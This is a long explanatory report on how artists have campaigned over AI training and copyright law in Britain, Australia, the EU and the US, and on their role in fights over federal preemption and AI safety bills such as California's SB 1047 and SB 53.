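| Training at OpenAI | No single tool for all kinds of work | OpenAI promised one by 2025 | Apparently never released |

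One explanation is that changes to outputs are easier to see and cost less than changes to training. The evidence supports the part about visibility. Cranston could check whether Sora 2 still produced his face, and a journalist could test it the same afternoon, but no illustrator can run a similar test to find out whether Stable Diffusion 3 was trained on their work.

Cost is a less reliable guide to whether a company would make a change. OpenAI could easily remove Sky because ChatGPT had other voices. Policing Sora 2 required filters and human reviewers, and it limited a feature that had helped make the app popular. Leaving listed images out of a future training dataset should be fairly cheap, but retraining a finished model is expensive, and Stability AI never offered to do that.

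The complaints about outputs came from film stars, talent agencies and studios, often with a plausible legal claim. Most complaints about training came from authors and illustrators, and US courts had not yet decided whether training without permission was legal. Companies may therefore have been responding to who complained and how likely they were to win in court, rather than to what the complaint was about. The comparison also rests on only five cases, four of them from one company.

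Companies change their training practices when they need a rights holder's permission, as Ethovox did with voice actors and the music generators did in the licenses that settled their lawsuits. Public pressure alone has won only one real concession on training, from Stability AI. In that case, artists could search Stable Diffusion's original dataset for their own pictures because it was "ostensibly open," as the European Open Source AI Index's *Stable Diffusion* puts it. A developer that keeps its training data secret is harder to confront in this way, so campaigns like the illustrators' may give companies another reason not to disclose it.

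## Campaigns over government plans for copyright and AI training

An AI company has to bargain over training data only if the law requires permission to use it. Since 2022 several governments have considered changing copyright law, mostly to attract AI investment, and artists have campaigned to stop them. Artists have also asked for a new legal duty on developers to disclose what they trained their models on.

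### Four ways to regulate training

| Approach | May a developer train without asking? | What an artist who objects can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception | Yes | Very little | Japan, Singapore |
| Exception with an opt-out | Yes, unless the owner has objected | Mark the work as off limits | European Union |
| License requirement | No | Refuse, or name a price | Australia's current law, in effect |
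| Leave it to the courts | It depends on how judges apply older law | Sue | United States |

The AI companies' main argument for an exception is again that licensing is impractical. OpenAI and Anthropic have made this argument in Australia, according to *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (Dino, 2026). A single web page can hold an article, a photograph and a song lyric with three different owners. The companies can also train elsewhere. The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* argues that a country that turns training away loses both the economic benefits and relationships it may need to keep its access to the most advanced models.

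Researchers have a separate case for changing the law. British law has allowed computer analysis of copyrighted works since 2014, but only for noncommercial research. A university team that works with a company, or releases a model that companies can use, may fall outside the rule. License fees that OpenAI could easily pay might also end a university project. These are good reasons to widen the research exception, but they don't show that commercial developers should be able to train on copyrighted works for free.

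Artists object that an opt-out puts the work on the wrong person. The usual tool is robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a website automated programs should leave alone. The site's owner controls the file, so a photographer can't use it to protect a picture on a newspaper's site. An exception also weakens artists in any negotiation, because a developer has little reason to pay for work it is already allowed to use.

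They also dispute the claim that licensing is impractical. APRA AMCOS, which licenses music for songwriters and publishers in Australia and New Zealand, says no major AI platform has asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years. Rod Sims, a former head of Australia's competition regulator, said supermarkets routinely deal with far more suppliers than AI companies would have to. Both points are convincing for music and news, where a few organizations control large catalogs. They are weaker for books, where Meta found nobody who could license authors' rights collectively, and weaker still for ordinary web pages.

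### Britain's consultation and the silent album

In 2022 Britain's Conservative government proposed a copyright exception for data mining for any purpose, with no opt-out for rights holders. It dropped the plan the next year after the creative industries objected. The Labour government that followed proposed an exception with an opt-out.

The UK government's consultation ran from December 17, 2024, to February 25, 2025, and offered four options, according to the government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Britain could leave copyright law unchanged, require a license in every case, create a broad exception, or create an exception with an opt-out. The government said at the start that it preferred the exception with an opt-out, combined with duties on developers to be more open about their data.

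More than 11,500 people and organizations responded to the consultation, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. The government later reported that 88% of those who used its online form wanted a license requirement and 3% wanted the opt-out. Respondents chose to take part, and campaigners had urged artists to do so, so the figures show how strongly the creative industries felt but are weak evidence of wider public opinion.

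On the closing day, more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush and Annie Lennox, released *Is This What We Want?*, an album of recordings of empty studios and concert halls. Its 12 track titles together spell out a demand that the British government not legalize music theft for the benefit of AI companies. Ed Newton-Rex, who had criticized OpenAI's Media Manager, organized the album. The same day, national newspapers ran a campaign against the plan on their front pages. Newspapers own copyrights too, and they could give the musicians' cause more publicity than the musicians could have bought.

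### Baroness Kidron's amendments

The campaign gained some leverage in the House of Lords, Parliament's unelected upper chamber, which can amend and delay most bills but rarely blocks them for good. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits there as an independent, added amendments on AI to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, a government measure mostly about other uses of data.

Beeban Kidron's early amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill would have made developers follow British copyright law if they sold AI services in Britain, wherever they had trained their models. The House of Commons, where the government had a large majority, removed them. She then proposed a narrower amendment that would have required developers to tell copyright owners which works they had used. On May 10, 2025, more than 400 artists and executives, including Elton John, Paul McCartney and Dua Lipa, published a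 letter to the prime minister, Keir Starmer, supporting the amendment. Two days later the Lords backed it by 272 votes to 125.

The Commons rejected the Lords' amendment, partly on the ground that it would require public spending, which only the Commons can authorize. Ministers also said it was too early to legislate on one part of the problem. The Lords kept sending back new versions, a process that Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026) calls parliamentary "ping pong," but gave way in early June. The bill became law on June 19 without any duty on AI developers.

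In return the government agreed to publish, by March 18, 2026, an economic assessment of all four options and a report on the use of copyright works in AI development. The concession was small compared with what Kidron had asked for, but it forced ministers to compare their preferred option with the alternatives in public and by a fixed date.

### What British artists stopped and what they failed to get

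The government published the report on the last permitted day and said that it no longer preferred an exception with an opt-out. Birketts' *Copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that the government did not take up any of the other three options. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard calls the result "a pause and reset," and Osborne Clarke says that all the options remain open.

British copyright law is the same as it was before the consultation. Artists stopped a change that would have weakened their position, but they did not win a license requirement that covers training abroad or a right to know what is in a training dataset. The lack of a requirement for foreign training matters because a company can train a model abroad and offer it in Britain, as the Getty case in London showed.

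Follow-up work has been slow. In a letter of October 13, 2026 (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026), Caroline Dinenage, the chair of the culture committee, asked the creative industries minister which minister was now responsible for the subject. She also asked when the government would start its consultation on digital replicas, which it had scheduled for the summer, and when it would publish a promised review of how creators can control their work online.

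Edward Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, asked for a legal duty to disclose training data. Five children's book illustrators promoted it through their campaign, We Are Better Than This, but they had no bill to attach their demand to and no front-page coverage. The petition passed 10,000 signatures, about a tenth of the number at which Parliament considers a debate. The government replied in August 2026 that it would look at best practice as part of the same review, which falls well short of a legal duty.

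The timing of the government's retreat is consistent with artists having influenced it, and Stevens & Bolton's *AI and copyright* (2026) concludes that the creative industries' views "did not fall on deaf ears." But the opt-out also had little support among AI companies. OpenAI and Google had both asked for a broader exception, so the government dropped a plan that neither side much wanted. It could have moved toward the companies instead, and the creative industries are the most likely reason it did not. Famous musicians drew attention to the campaign, while newspapers, publishers and record labels did much of the organizing. In ALCS's *If authors can’t make a living, we will all be poorer* (2026), Dinenage said she was struck by how widely creators shared the concern, well beyond stars such as John and McCartney.

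### Australia rules out an exception

Australia has no general fair use defense, so AI companies cannot lawfully train there on most local work without permission. In 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, suggested a text-and-data-mining exception. Musicians argued against it before a Senate committee that October, and the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled it out on October 26. Her ministry said in *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges* that an exception would let developers use creators' work "for free and without permission."

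Artists treated the decision as a victory, and Templeman (2025), the government's special envoy for the arts, described it as a significant week for the creative industries. The decision did not settle the question of consent. Mallesons' *Creators first* quotes Rowland asking the two sides to find "sensible and workable solutions" that ensured compensation. The government then turned to licensing, and Milicevic and Giles (2025) explain in *Copyright and AI* that its possible models included a statutory license. Under such a license, the law gives permission on the owner's behalf and the user pays a fee. The government had therefore ruled out free training but could still allow training that artists could not refuse.

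### Data centers and a reversal

By July 2026, AI companies were offering to invest tens of billions of dollars in Australian data centers in exchange for the right to train on copyrighted work, and the governing Labor Party was divided, according to The Next Web's *Australia’s AI copyright fight now has a datacentre price tag* (2026). Anthropic linked A$21.6 billion of investment to certainty over copyright, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026).

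APRA AMCOS took a group of artists to Parliament to meet the arts minister, Tony Burke, and published an open letter with more than 7,000 signatures, according to AdNews' *Australian creatives petition Parliament to stop big tech’s copyright violations* (2026). About two weeks later, on July 15, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised that no company would train AI on Australian work without the artist's control, including control of the price. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), a group of creative-industry organizations, later quoted his words back to him: "Anything less, is theft." *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay*, published in the University of Melbourne's magazine Pursuit, interpreted the promise as a decision to require a license in every case.

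That reading lasted two months. On September 15 an independent senator, David Pocock, tabled confidential consultation documents titled "AI on Australian Terms." Williams (2026), in *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed*, describes two options:

- An AI company that made financial deals with enough rights holders could then train on any other Australian material that its owner had not protected.
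- An AI company would sign deals with rights holders' organizations and collecting societies, which collect license fees for many owners at once. The deals would also cover creators in the same field who did not belong to the organization.

Under either option, creators who objected would have to "digitally protect" their work. The opposition's legal affairs spokesperson, Michaelia Cash, called this a text-and-data-mining exception "with an opt-out bolted on." That describes the first option well, but the second is closer to a license because someone would negotiate a price, though an individual artist might never have agreed to it.

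Accounts of the proposals vary. In November, Dino reported that one option was a central fund for creators, paid for by AI companies. The News Media Alliance (2026), which represents US publishers, wrote to Albanese about a fund, a quota of deals and a form of collective licensing. The government had not released a draft bill by early November.

### How the Australian options would affect artists

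Requiring AI companies to sign a set number of deals would help the rights holders who sold first and hurt the rest. If a company needed agreements with 20 rights holders, large publishers and record labels would compete to be among them, which would push the price down. Once it had signed all 20, the company could use everyone else's unprotected work without paying, so a self-published novelist's only bargaining power would be the ability to opt out.

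A fund could pay creators who would never get a licensing deal of their own. *The Strategist* claims that creators would receive more from a fund than they are likely to get by negotiating directly, which is plausible for many of them if AI companies really have not been asking for licenses. The payments might still be tiny. Not AI's to Take, a campaign against the proposals, puts employment in Australia's creative and media sector at almost 600,000. If a fund paid out, for illustration, A$100 million a year, an equal split would give each worker about A$167. Leaving out the many workers who own no copyrights would raise the shares, but foreign creators might also have claims. The Digital Creators Coalition says that a fund reserved for Australians would break Australia's trade agreement with the United States.

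Collective licensing looks best for individual artists if the organization negotiates hard and finds the people it owes. It also gives bodies like APRA AMCOS a role and an income. APRA AMCOS's chief executive, Dean Ormston, nonetheless opposed the leaked plans. He offered AI companies collective licensing with the right to refuse, saying, "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price."

The fund resembles something Anthropic reportedly wanted. On the morning of Albanese's speech, AdNews' *Copyright move unlikely in Office of AI announcement* (2026) reported that the company was said to be offering a pool of money for content if it could deal with owners through a simple system. This is some evidence that the companies influenced the proposals. The artists' influence shows in the document's principles, which include "compensation" and "control," but an opt-out gives artists much less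 control than Albanese had promised.

### The "Not AI's to Take" campaign

In VicNews' *Opt in to opt out?* (2026), the Australian media and entertainment union, MEAA, criticized the government for meeting executives from OpenAI and Anthropic within days of the leak. OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, reportedly said that the company was not ready to discuss training in Australia until it got past "the gating problem of the copyright barriers." Ormston replied that an offer conditional on a country rewriting its property law "is not investment." However, companies may not need the change to build data centers. Anthropic signed its first Australian data center deal the same month, and Williams reports that it was expected to use the site to run Claude, but not to train it unless the law changed.

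Organizations abroad joined in because a model trained in Australia could be used anywhere. All 23 members of the Creators' Rights Alliance, a British coalition, signed a letter, according to its *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (2026). In the US, the Authors Guild collected authors' signatures through *Australia May Legalize AI Training on Your Books*. Most signatories of the News Media Alliance's letter represent publishers, record companies or licensing organizations, and a smaller number are artists' groups such as the Association of Illustrators.

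Some of the campaigners' legal claims are doubtful. The Alliance wrote that Australia would differ from the United States, which it said does not allow "unfettered use" of copyrighted work without negotiation. Sims likewise said that AI companies were seeking in Australia what they could not get in America. But Judge Alsup had ruled that Anthropic needed no license to train on books it had bought. Sims's warning of a constitutional challenge had a stronger basis, since the Australian constitution requires "just terms" when the government acquires property. A court would still have to decide that a training right takes property from copyright owners.

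In November APRA launched "Not AI's to Take" with the Australian Society of Authors, the recording industry association ARIA and *The Guardian*, according to The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026). C21Media's *SPA backs campaign to protect Australian creativity from unauthorised AI* reported that the country's independent film and television producers also joined. The campaign demands permission and agreed payment before any training, and asks supporters to write to their members of Parliament. Its petition had 13,530 signatures a few weeks into the campaign.

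On November 24 a parliamentary committee recommended making it "easier and fairer" for creators to get paid when companies train large language models in Australia, with transparency about training data and strong penalties for companies that broke the rules. It did not explain how payment would work. Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators’ work*, points out that a payment scheme assumes training can go ahead, whereas the campaigners want a right to refuse it. On November 20 a law firm had announced that it was investigating a class action against AI developers, which would test in court whether they need permission. The government expects to publish draft legislation in early 2027.

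### The European Union's disclosure rules

European artists started from a weaker position because the EU had already adopted an opt-out before generative AI became widely known. The 2019 copyright directive lets companies mine lawfully accessible works for commercial purposes unless the owner has reserved the right.

The EU was still negotiating the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, when ChatGPT appeared, so artists had a chance to influence the law. In a letter on April 19, 2023, a group of 42 German associations and unions representing more than 140,000 authors and performers called for stricter rules on generative AI. Eight days later, leading members of the European Parliament agreed to add a duty to disclose copyrighted training material. That was too soon for the letter to have been the only cause, but the new clause closely matched what the groups had demanded.

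The final act, adopted in 2024, places two duties on companies that provide general-purpose models:

- They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect opt-outs.
- They must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training.

The duties began to apply in August 2025, a year before the European Commission could fine a company for breaking them. By then, creators' groups thought the Commission had removed most of the second duty's value. Under its template, published in July 2025, developers must name their main datasets and list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content taken. They don't have to list individual works. A novelist may learn that a developer copied a certain website, but not whether her book was in the data, and a small site may not appear at all.

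That month, about 40 organizations of creators and rights holders protested that the measures failed to protect them. The Commission had a reason not to require a full public list, since developers consider their data a trade secret and an exact list could run to billions of items. But a developer could keep the full list private and still let authors search it for their own names.

The EU consulted again on copyright and generative AI in late 2026, and the WGA's western branch responded in November. The consultation does not bind the Commission, but it lets artists challenge the 2019 opt-out rule itself. They could not easily do so through the AI Act because that law left that rule in place.

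### The United States

In October 2024 Newton-Rex published the Statement on AI Training, a single sentence stating that unlicensed training is an unjust threat to creators' livelihoods and "must not be permitted." More than 10,000 people signed it before its release, including the actor Julianne Moore, the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro and Thom Yorke of Radiohead. The total later passed 50,000. No one was obliged to respond, because the statement did not name a bill, agency or company.

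A letter from the film industry the following March had a clearer target, the national AI plan on which the White House was collecting comments. OpenAI and Google had asked for the plan to protect training on copyrighted material, and OpenAI warned that America could otherwise lose its lead to China. The letter's more than 400 signatories, including Ben Stiller and Cate Blanchett, urged the administration not to weaken copyright for the benefit of very rich companies. The plan, published in July 2025, did not deal with copyright, so it contained neither the protection the companies had requested nor a commitment to the artists.

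The Copyright Office gave artists more support. It released its report on AI training on May 9, 2025, after receiving over 10,000 comments. The Office placed uses of copyrighted work on a spectrum. It considered noncommercial research that does not reproduce works in its output likely to be fair use, and copying from pirate sources to generate competing material unlikely to be fair use when licenses are reasonably available. The Office also accepted the market dilution argument, which Judge Chhabria took up the next month.

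It recommended letting the licensing market develop rather than asking Congress for a new law, and suggested considering extended collective licensing, like Australia's second option, only where the market failed. An Indian technology association cited this advice against a compulsory license in India, and the Digital Creators Coalition then drew on that citation to use the advice against Australia's plans.

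President Trump dismissed the head of the Copyright Office, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the report came out. Many supporters of the artists linked the two events, but he had dismissed her superior, the Librarian of Congress, before the report appeared, so the motive is uncertain. Perlmutter sued to keep her post. In July Trump said that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every book or article a model learned from. In its legislative framework of March 2026, the White House said it believed that training does not infringe copyright but left the question to the courts. It also suggested that Congress consider letting rights holders negotiate collectively without antitrust liability, which the Authors Guild had wanted since 2023. The administration has since backed fair use in the *New York Times* case.

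### Disclosure laws in the United States and Europe

American artists have also asked legislators for disclosure, which does not require anyone to settle whether training is legal. The main rules and proposals differ in how much they would tell an individual artist:

| Measure | Who gets the information | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The public | The main sources of the training data |
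| California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026 | The public | A general description of the datasets, including whether they contain copyrighted material |
| California's AB 412, introduced in 2025 | A copyright owner who asks | Whether the developer used the owner's work |
| The TRAIN Act, a federal bill | A copyright owner who obtains a subpoena | Records that identify the works copied |

The two measures in force are the least useful to an artist who wants to sue or charge a fee. AB 412 would help much more, because an illustrator could ask a developer whether it had used her pictures without hiring a lawyer. The California Assembly passed the bill in 2025, but it stalled in the state Senate that year. Developers objected to the cost of tracing ownership across large datasets. Their objection has merit because most files carry no reliable record of who owns them, but searching for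 works that an owner has already identified is a smaller task than cataloging everything. Developers also have reason to resist because an honest answer could lead to a lawsuit.

### Why similar petitions had different results

The number of signatures explains almost nothing about a petition's effect. The Statement on AI Training had more than 50,000 and changed no law, while the letter supporting Kidron had about 400 and arrived two days before a vote that the government lost. A petition seems to matter when an official must soon make a decision and someone in the process can obstruct it. For British artists, that someone was the House of Lords, and for the German campaigners it was the European Parliament, which was still amending its bill. American film workers had a decision to influence, but nobody inside the White House could force a concession.

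Artists have also done better at defending existing law than at adding to it. Governments in Britain and Australia could satisfy them by leaving the law unchanged, which costs no money and needs no vote. To create a disclosure duty, a government must draft a rule, find a regulator and overcome the companies' opposition. The EU's duty is the main exception, but the Commission settled its most important details after the public campaign had ended.

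AI companies' preferences also affect what happens to these plans. Britain's opt-out was easier to abandon because the largest developers had asked for something else. According to the Digital Creators Coalition, India has not moved forward with its plan for a compulsory license with payment after the US government, the creative industries and the technology sector all opposed it. In Australia, the companies tied investment to a change they wanted, and by September a promise the government had made in October 2025 and strengthened in July 2026 was in doubt.

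Artists' victories against government plans are fragile. Britain dropped a proposed copyright exception in 2023 and proposed another in 2024. An AI company that loses can return with a larger investment or a slightly different scheme, whereas artists have to find money, famous supporters and sympathetic legislators for each campaign. A statutory right to refuse the use of their work in AI training would be harder to reverse than a minister's assurance, but no campaign has yet persuaded any of the governments discussed in this section to enact a new right of this kind.

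## Artists in the fights over federal preemption and AI safety bills

Most campaigns by artists have been about their own work, voices and faces. In the United States, artists have also joined two broader disputes. One is about preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, and the other is about how to prevent catastrophes caused by the most powerful AI models.

### The proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws

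In 2025 Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to President Trump's tax and budget bill. Artists had an interest in the outcome because states had passed laws against unauthorized voice and face replicas, but Congress had passed no general law against them.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to federal money. His first version barred states that regulated AI from a $42 billion broadband fund, according to Insurance Journal (2025). A revised version applied only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. If the money were split equally among the 50 states, a state that kept its AI laws would have given up about $840 million under the first version and $10 million under the second. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans still objected that the clause put popular internet grants at risk, while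 others thought their states' AI laws were worth keeping.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had two reasons to resist the moratorium: children's online safety and the Nashville music industry, which TIME (2025) identifies as core issues for her. She feared that the moratorium would block her state's ELVIS Act, which protects people against AI imitations of their voices. According to Axios (2025), she first offered Cruz a two-year pause that exempted existing state AI laws, including the ELVIS Act, as well as child-safety laws and civil torts.

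Cruz insisted that his text did not affect the ELVIS Act "in any way," Privacy Daily (2025) reported. Another Republican, Lindsey Graham, said he was trying to help the two senators find a solution. Protection for musicians had become a sticking point in a broader dispute over AI regulation.

### The compromise and the 99–1 vote

On June 29, 2025, Blackburn announced a compromise with Cruz. The moratorium would last five years and exempt state laws on child safety and on people's names, images, voices and likenesses. But even an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

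That condition could have made the exemption worthless. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that the text seemed drafted specifically to address Blackburn's concerns about recording artists and child sexual abuse material, but would probably fail to protect the laws she cared about. If a singer sued the maker of a voice-cloning app under the ELVIS Act, the company could argue that liability for its software was a disproportionate burden, and the singer would have to win that argument as well as the original claim. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, warned that even the ELVIS Act was still at risk, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*.

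Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day. She said the clause could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives," MeriTalk reported. With the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins, she proposed removing the moratorium altogether, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). The Senate agreed 99 to 1 early on July 1, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* reports. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against.

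The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to remove the clause after his deal collapsed. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so if every Democrat opposed the moratorium, four Republicans were enough to defeat it. Blackburn and Collins were two of them, and in a contest that close, Blackburn's loyalty to Nashville could matter a great deal.

### What musicians contributed to the result

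Many other groups opposed the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn writes in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children*, published by her office, that 37 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors spoke out against it before the vote. Tennessee's Republican attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, appeared at a virtual press conference with Blackburn, Cantwell and Washington State's Democratic attorney general, according to the Nashville Scene. State officials had a reason to object regardless of the effect on musicians, because the moratorium would have limited their own powers.

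The failed compromise helps separate these causes. It offered musicians an exemption, though an unreliable one, and Blackburn was willing to accept the deal. TIME reports that the deal then drew loud criticism, especially from people working on children's online safety. Cruz complained that it had "protected the rights of creative artists, but outside interests opposed that deal," according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*.

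Musicians deserve some credit for Blackburn's early resistance, and their concerns clearly shaped the wording of the compromise. They probably did not cause the compromise to collapse. Child-safety groups more likely did, with help from the governors and attorneys general who had made the moratorium unpopular among Republicans.

### The executive order of December 2025

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn, seeking to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defense bill. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, led a coalition of more than 250 organizations against the ban, according to its *AI Executive Order a Giveaway to David Sacks & Big Tech* (2025). Conservative populists were also mobilizing against David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *The far right is mobilizing against Trump AI czar David Sacks* (2025). Congress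 left the ban out of the bill.

Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It instructs the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also tells the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that have them.

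The order asks two presidential advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws. Their draft must spare state laws on child safety, data centers and the government's own use of AI, along with "other topics as shall be determined." The list was missing from a version of the order that leaked in November (Stanford CIS, 2025). The White House later added child safety, but the list does not mention voice, likeness or creators. The exemptions apply only to the proposed legislation, so they do not stop the task force from suing.

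The order addresses artists' concerns in only one phrase, in its opening section, which says a national framework should ensure that "copyrights are respected." This gave artists little, because copyright is already federal law. Sacks had said that AI copyright would remain a federal matter, according to MRC Free Speech America (2025). The order did not protect the right of publicity, which states control.

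The Trichordist, an artists' rights blog, complained that Trump had signed the order among technology investors, with no musicians or unions present. It cited the conservative activists Steve Bannon and Mike Davis as allies in its criticism. The order could not by itself repeal the ELVIS Act or any other state law. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, argued that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Justice Department later joined the legal fight against Colorado's AI Act, which concerns discrimination by AI systems, not likeness.

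### Creators in the federal proposals of 2026

Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, took a leading part in writing its possible replacement. In March 2026 she released a draft bill meant to create "one federal rulebook" and protect "children, creators, conservatives, and communities." According to Roll Call (2026), she said Trump had asked her to attempt a draft. Sacks's own list, the "5 Cs," also included creators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026).

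That list resembles the "kids, creators, and conservatives" in Blackburn's statement against the moratorium. The resemblance suggests that supporters of preemption now thought they had to offer creators something, though it does not prove that the White House took the idea from her.

What they offered varied considerably:

| Proposal | State laws it would limit | Treatment of voice and likeness |
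|---|---|---|
| Blackburn-Cruz compromise, June 2025 | Most AI regulation, for five years | Exempt, unless the burden on AI was excessive |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Laws that conflict with federal AI policy | No exemption |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws that place "undue burdens" on AI | No specific exemption, but Congress should consider a federal right |
| White House talks with senators, June 2026 | State AI regulation, for three years | The NO FAKES Act would pass in exchange |
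| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | New duties on developers in three areas of safety | Outside those areas |

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would let states keep enforcing general laws against AI companies, including laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. An ordinary right-of-publicity law might survive on that basis. The ELVIS Act is more likely to be preempted, because it allows suits against the makers of voice-cloning tools, and the framework says states should not penalize developers for what other people do with their models. It also says states should not unduly burden the use of AI for activities that would be legal without it. A company could argue that if hiring a human impressionist is lawful, a state cannot ban using AI to imitate the same voice.

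The framework would also bar states from regulating AI development. That could threaten California's law on disclosing training data, which does not concern likeness. Creators could gain a federal right over their voices but lose one of the few ways to learn whether a company had used their work. According to Alston & Bird, Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft differs from the framework on copyright and developers' liability. In April, her office's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026) announced endorsements from advocates for the creative community.

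### The proposed trade for the NO FAKES Act

By June the White House was negotiating a package in which Congress would suspend state AI regulation for three years and in return pass the NO FAKES Act, the Kids Online Safety Act and an age-verification bill. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety laws* (Stan, 2026) reports that Blackburn was leading the work on the text. Free-speech groups objected.

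The package offered something to musicians and child-safety groups, who had both given Blackburn reasons to resist preemption in 2025. It offered much less to people worried about catastrophic risks, who would have lost state laws on the subject without getting an equivalent federal law. This was a sensible way to divide the opposition. It also shows that the artists' campaign had built enough demand for a bill that the White House saw value in offering it.

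Cruz blocked the NO FAKES Act in September, citing free speech. Raw Story described the clash as part of a long-running rift between him and Blackburn over AI regulation. Passing the bill on its own would have left supporters of preemption with less to trade, though there is no evidence that this motivated Cruz.

Other proposals dealt more directly with dangerous models. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft with a three-year preemption period. A safety group said the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The two representatives' FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Artists' laws fall mostly outside those areas,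 so the bill threatened safety campaigners' gains much more than artists'.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were considering in September a "duty of care" for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws. In November, Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act to "floor preemption," which would let states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. As of November 29, none of the main attempts to override state AI laws had become law, and Democrats were due to take control of the House in January.

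### Hollywood's support for SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to follow a written safety plan, assess whether a model could help cause a catastrophe such as a mass-casualty attack, and be able to shut the model down.

SAG-AFTRA supported the bill even though it did nothing about replicas, pay or copyright. More than a hundred entertainers then urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. In their letter, they argued that serious dangers from AI were no longer only science fiction, according to Government Technology. The signatories included the director Ava DuVernay, the producer Shonda Rhimes and the actors Jane Fonda, Pedro Pascal and Joseph Gordon-Levitt. SAG-AFTRA's president, chief negotiator, secretary-treasurer and 12 national board members also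 signed, according to The Verge.

Newsom had already signed the union's two bills on digital replicas by the time of this letter, so the entertainers were not simply trading support for SB 1047 for help with their own bills. Self-interest is easier to see in a September 19 letter on the website of the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA, 2024). Its signatories asked Newsom to approve SB 1047 together with AB 2013, the bill on disclosing training data.

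Newsom signed AB 2013 and vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. He objected that SB 1047 regulated models by size and cost, regardless of whether companies used them in risky settings. He also said it could give the public a false sense of security. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill.

The entertainers joined the campaign too late to influence the bill's text, so they could only ask Newsom to sign it. Their fame brought the bill publicity, but Newsom could refuse them without causing a strike or stopping any production. AB 2013 is not clear evidence of their influence either, because other groups wanted it and it required far less of developers.

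### SB 53 and the statement on superintelligence

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a different approach. Their work led to SB 53, which he signed in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, but it doesn't include SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Entertainers don't appear to have organized a letter for SB 53 on the scale of the one for SB 1047. Their earlier support may have helped keep the subject under discussion, but the experts and the bill's legislative sponsors deserve much more credit for the law.

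That October, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported doing so. Gordon-Levitt, the musician will.i.am and the actor Stephen Fry signed it, along with Bannon and prominent AI scientists. Like the artists' 2024 statement on training, it did not press any particular official for a decision.

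### Whether artists and safety campaigners want the same things

The argument for an alliance between artists and safety campaigners starts from the idea that artists are "the canaries in the coal mine," a phrase in The Verge's report on SB 1047. Companies copied artists' work and voices before most other workers felt any effect. Safety campaigners object that the same companies release products first and deal with the harm later. The Trichordist's *A Subtle Shift in US AI Policy* connects the two complaints by calling artists "the raw material" for a strategy of building first. An alliance would also combine film stars' ability to attract attention with safety researchers' ability to explain the technical risks.

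The counterargument is that payment can satisfy an artist but not a safety campaigner. If a developer bought a license for every book it trained on, it would meet writers' demand for compensation, but the model would be just as able to help someone plan an attack. The writers might even have a financial interest in the developer's growth. A model trained on pirated books could also pass every safety test.

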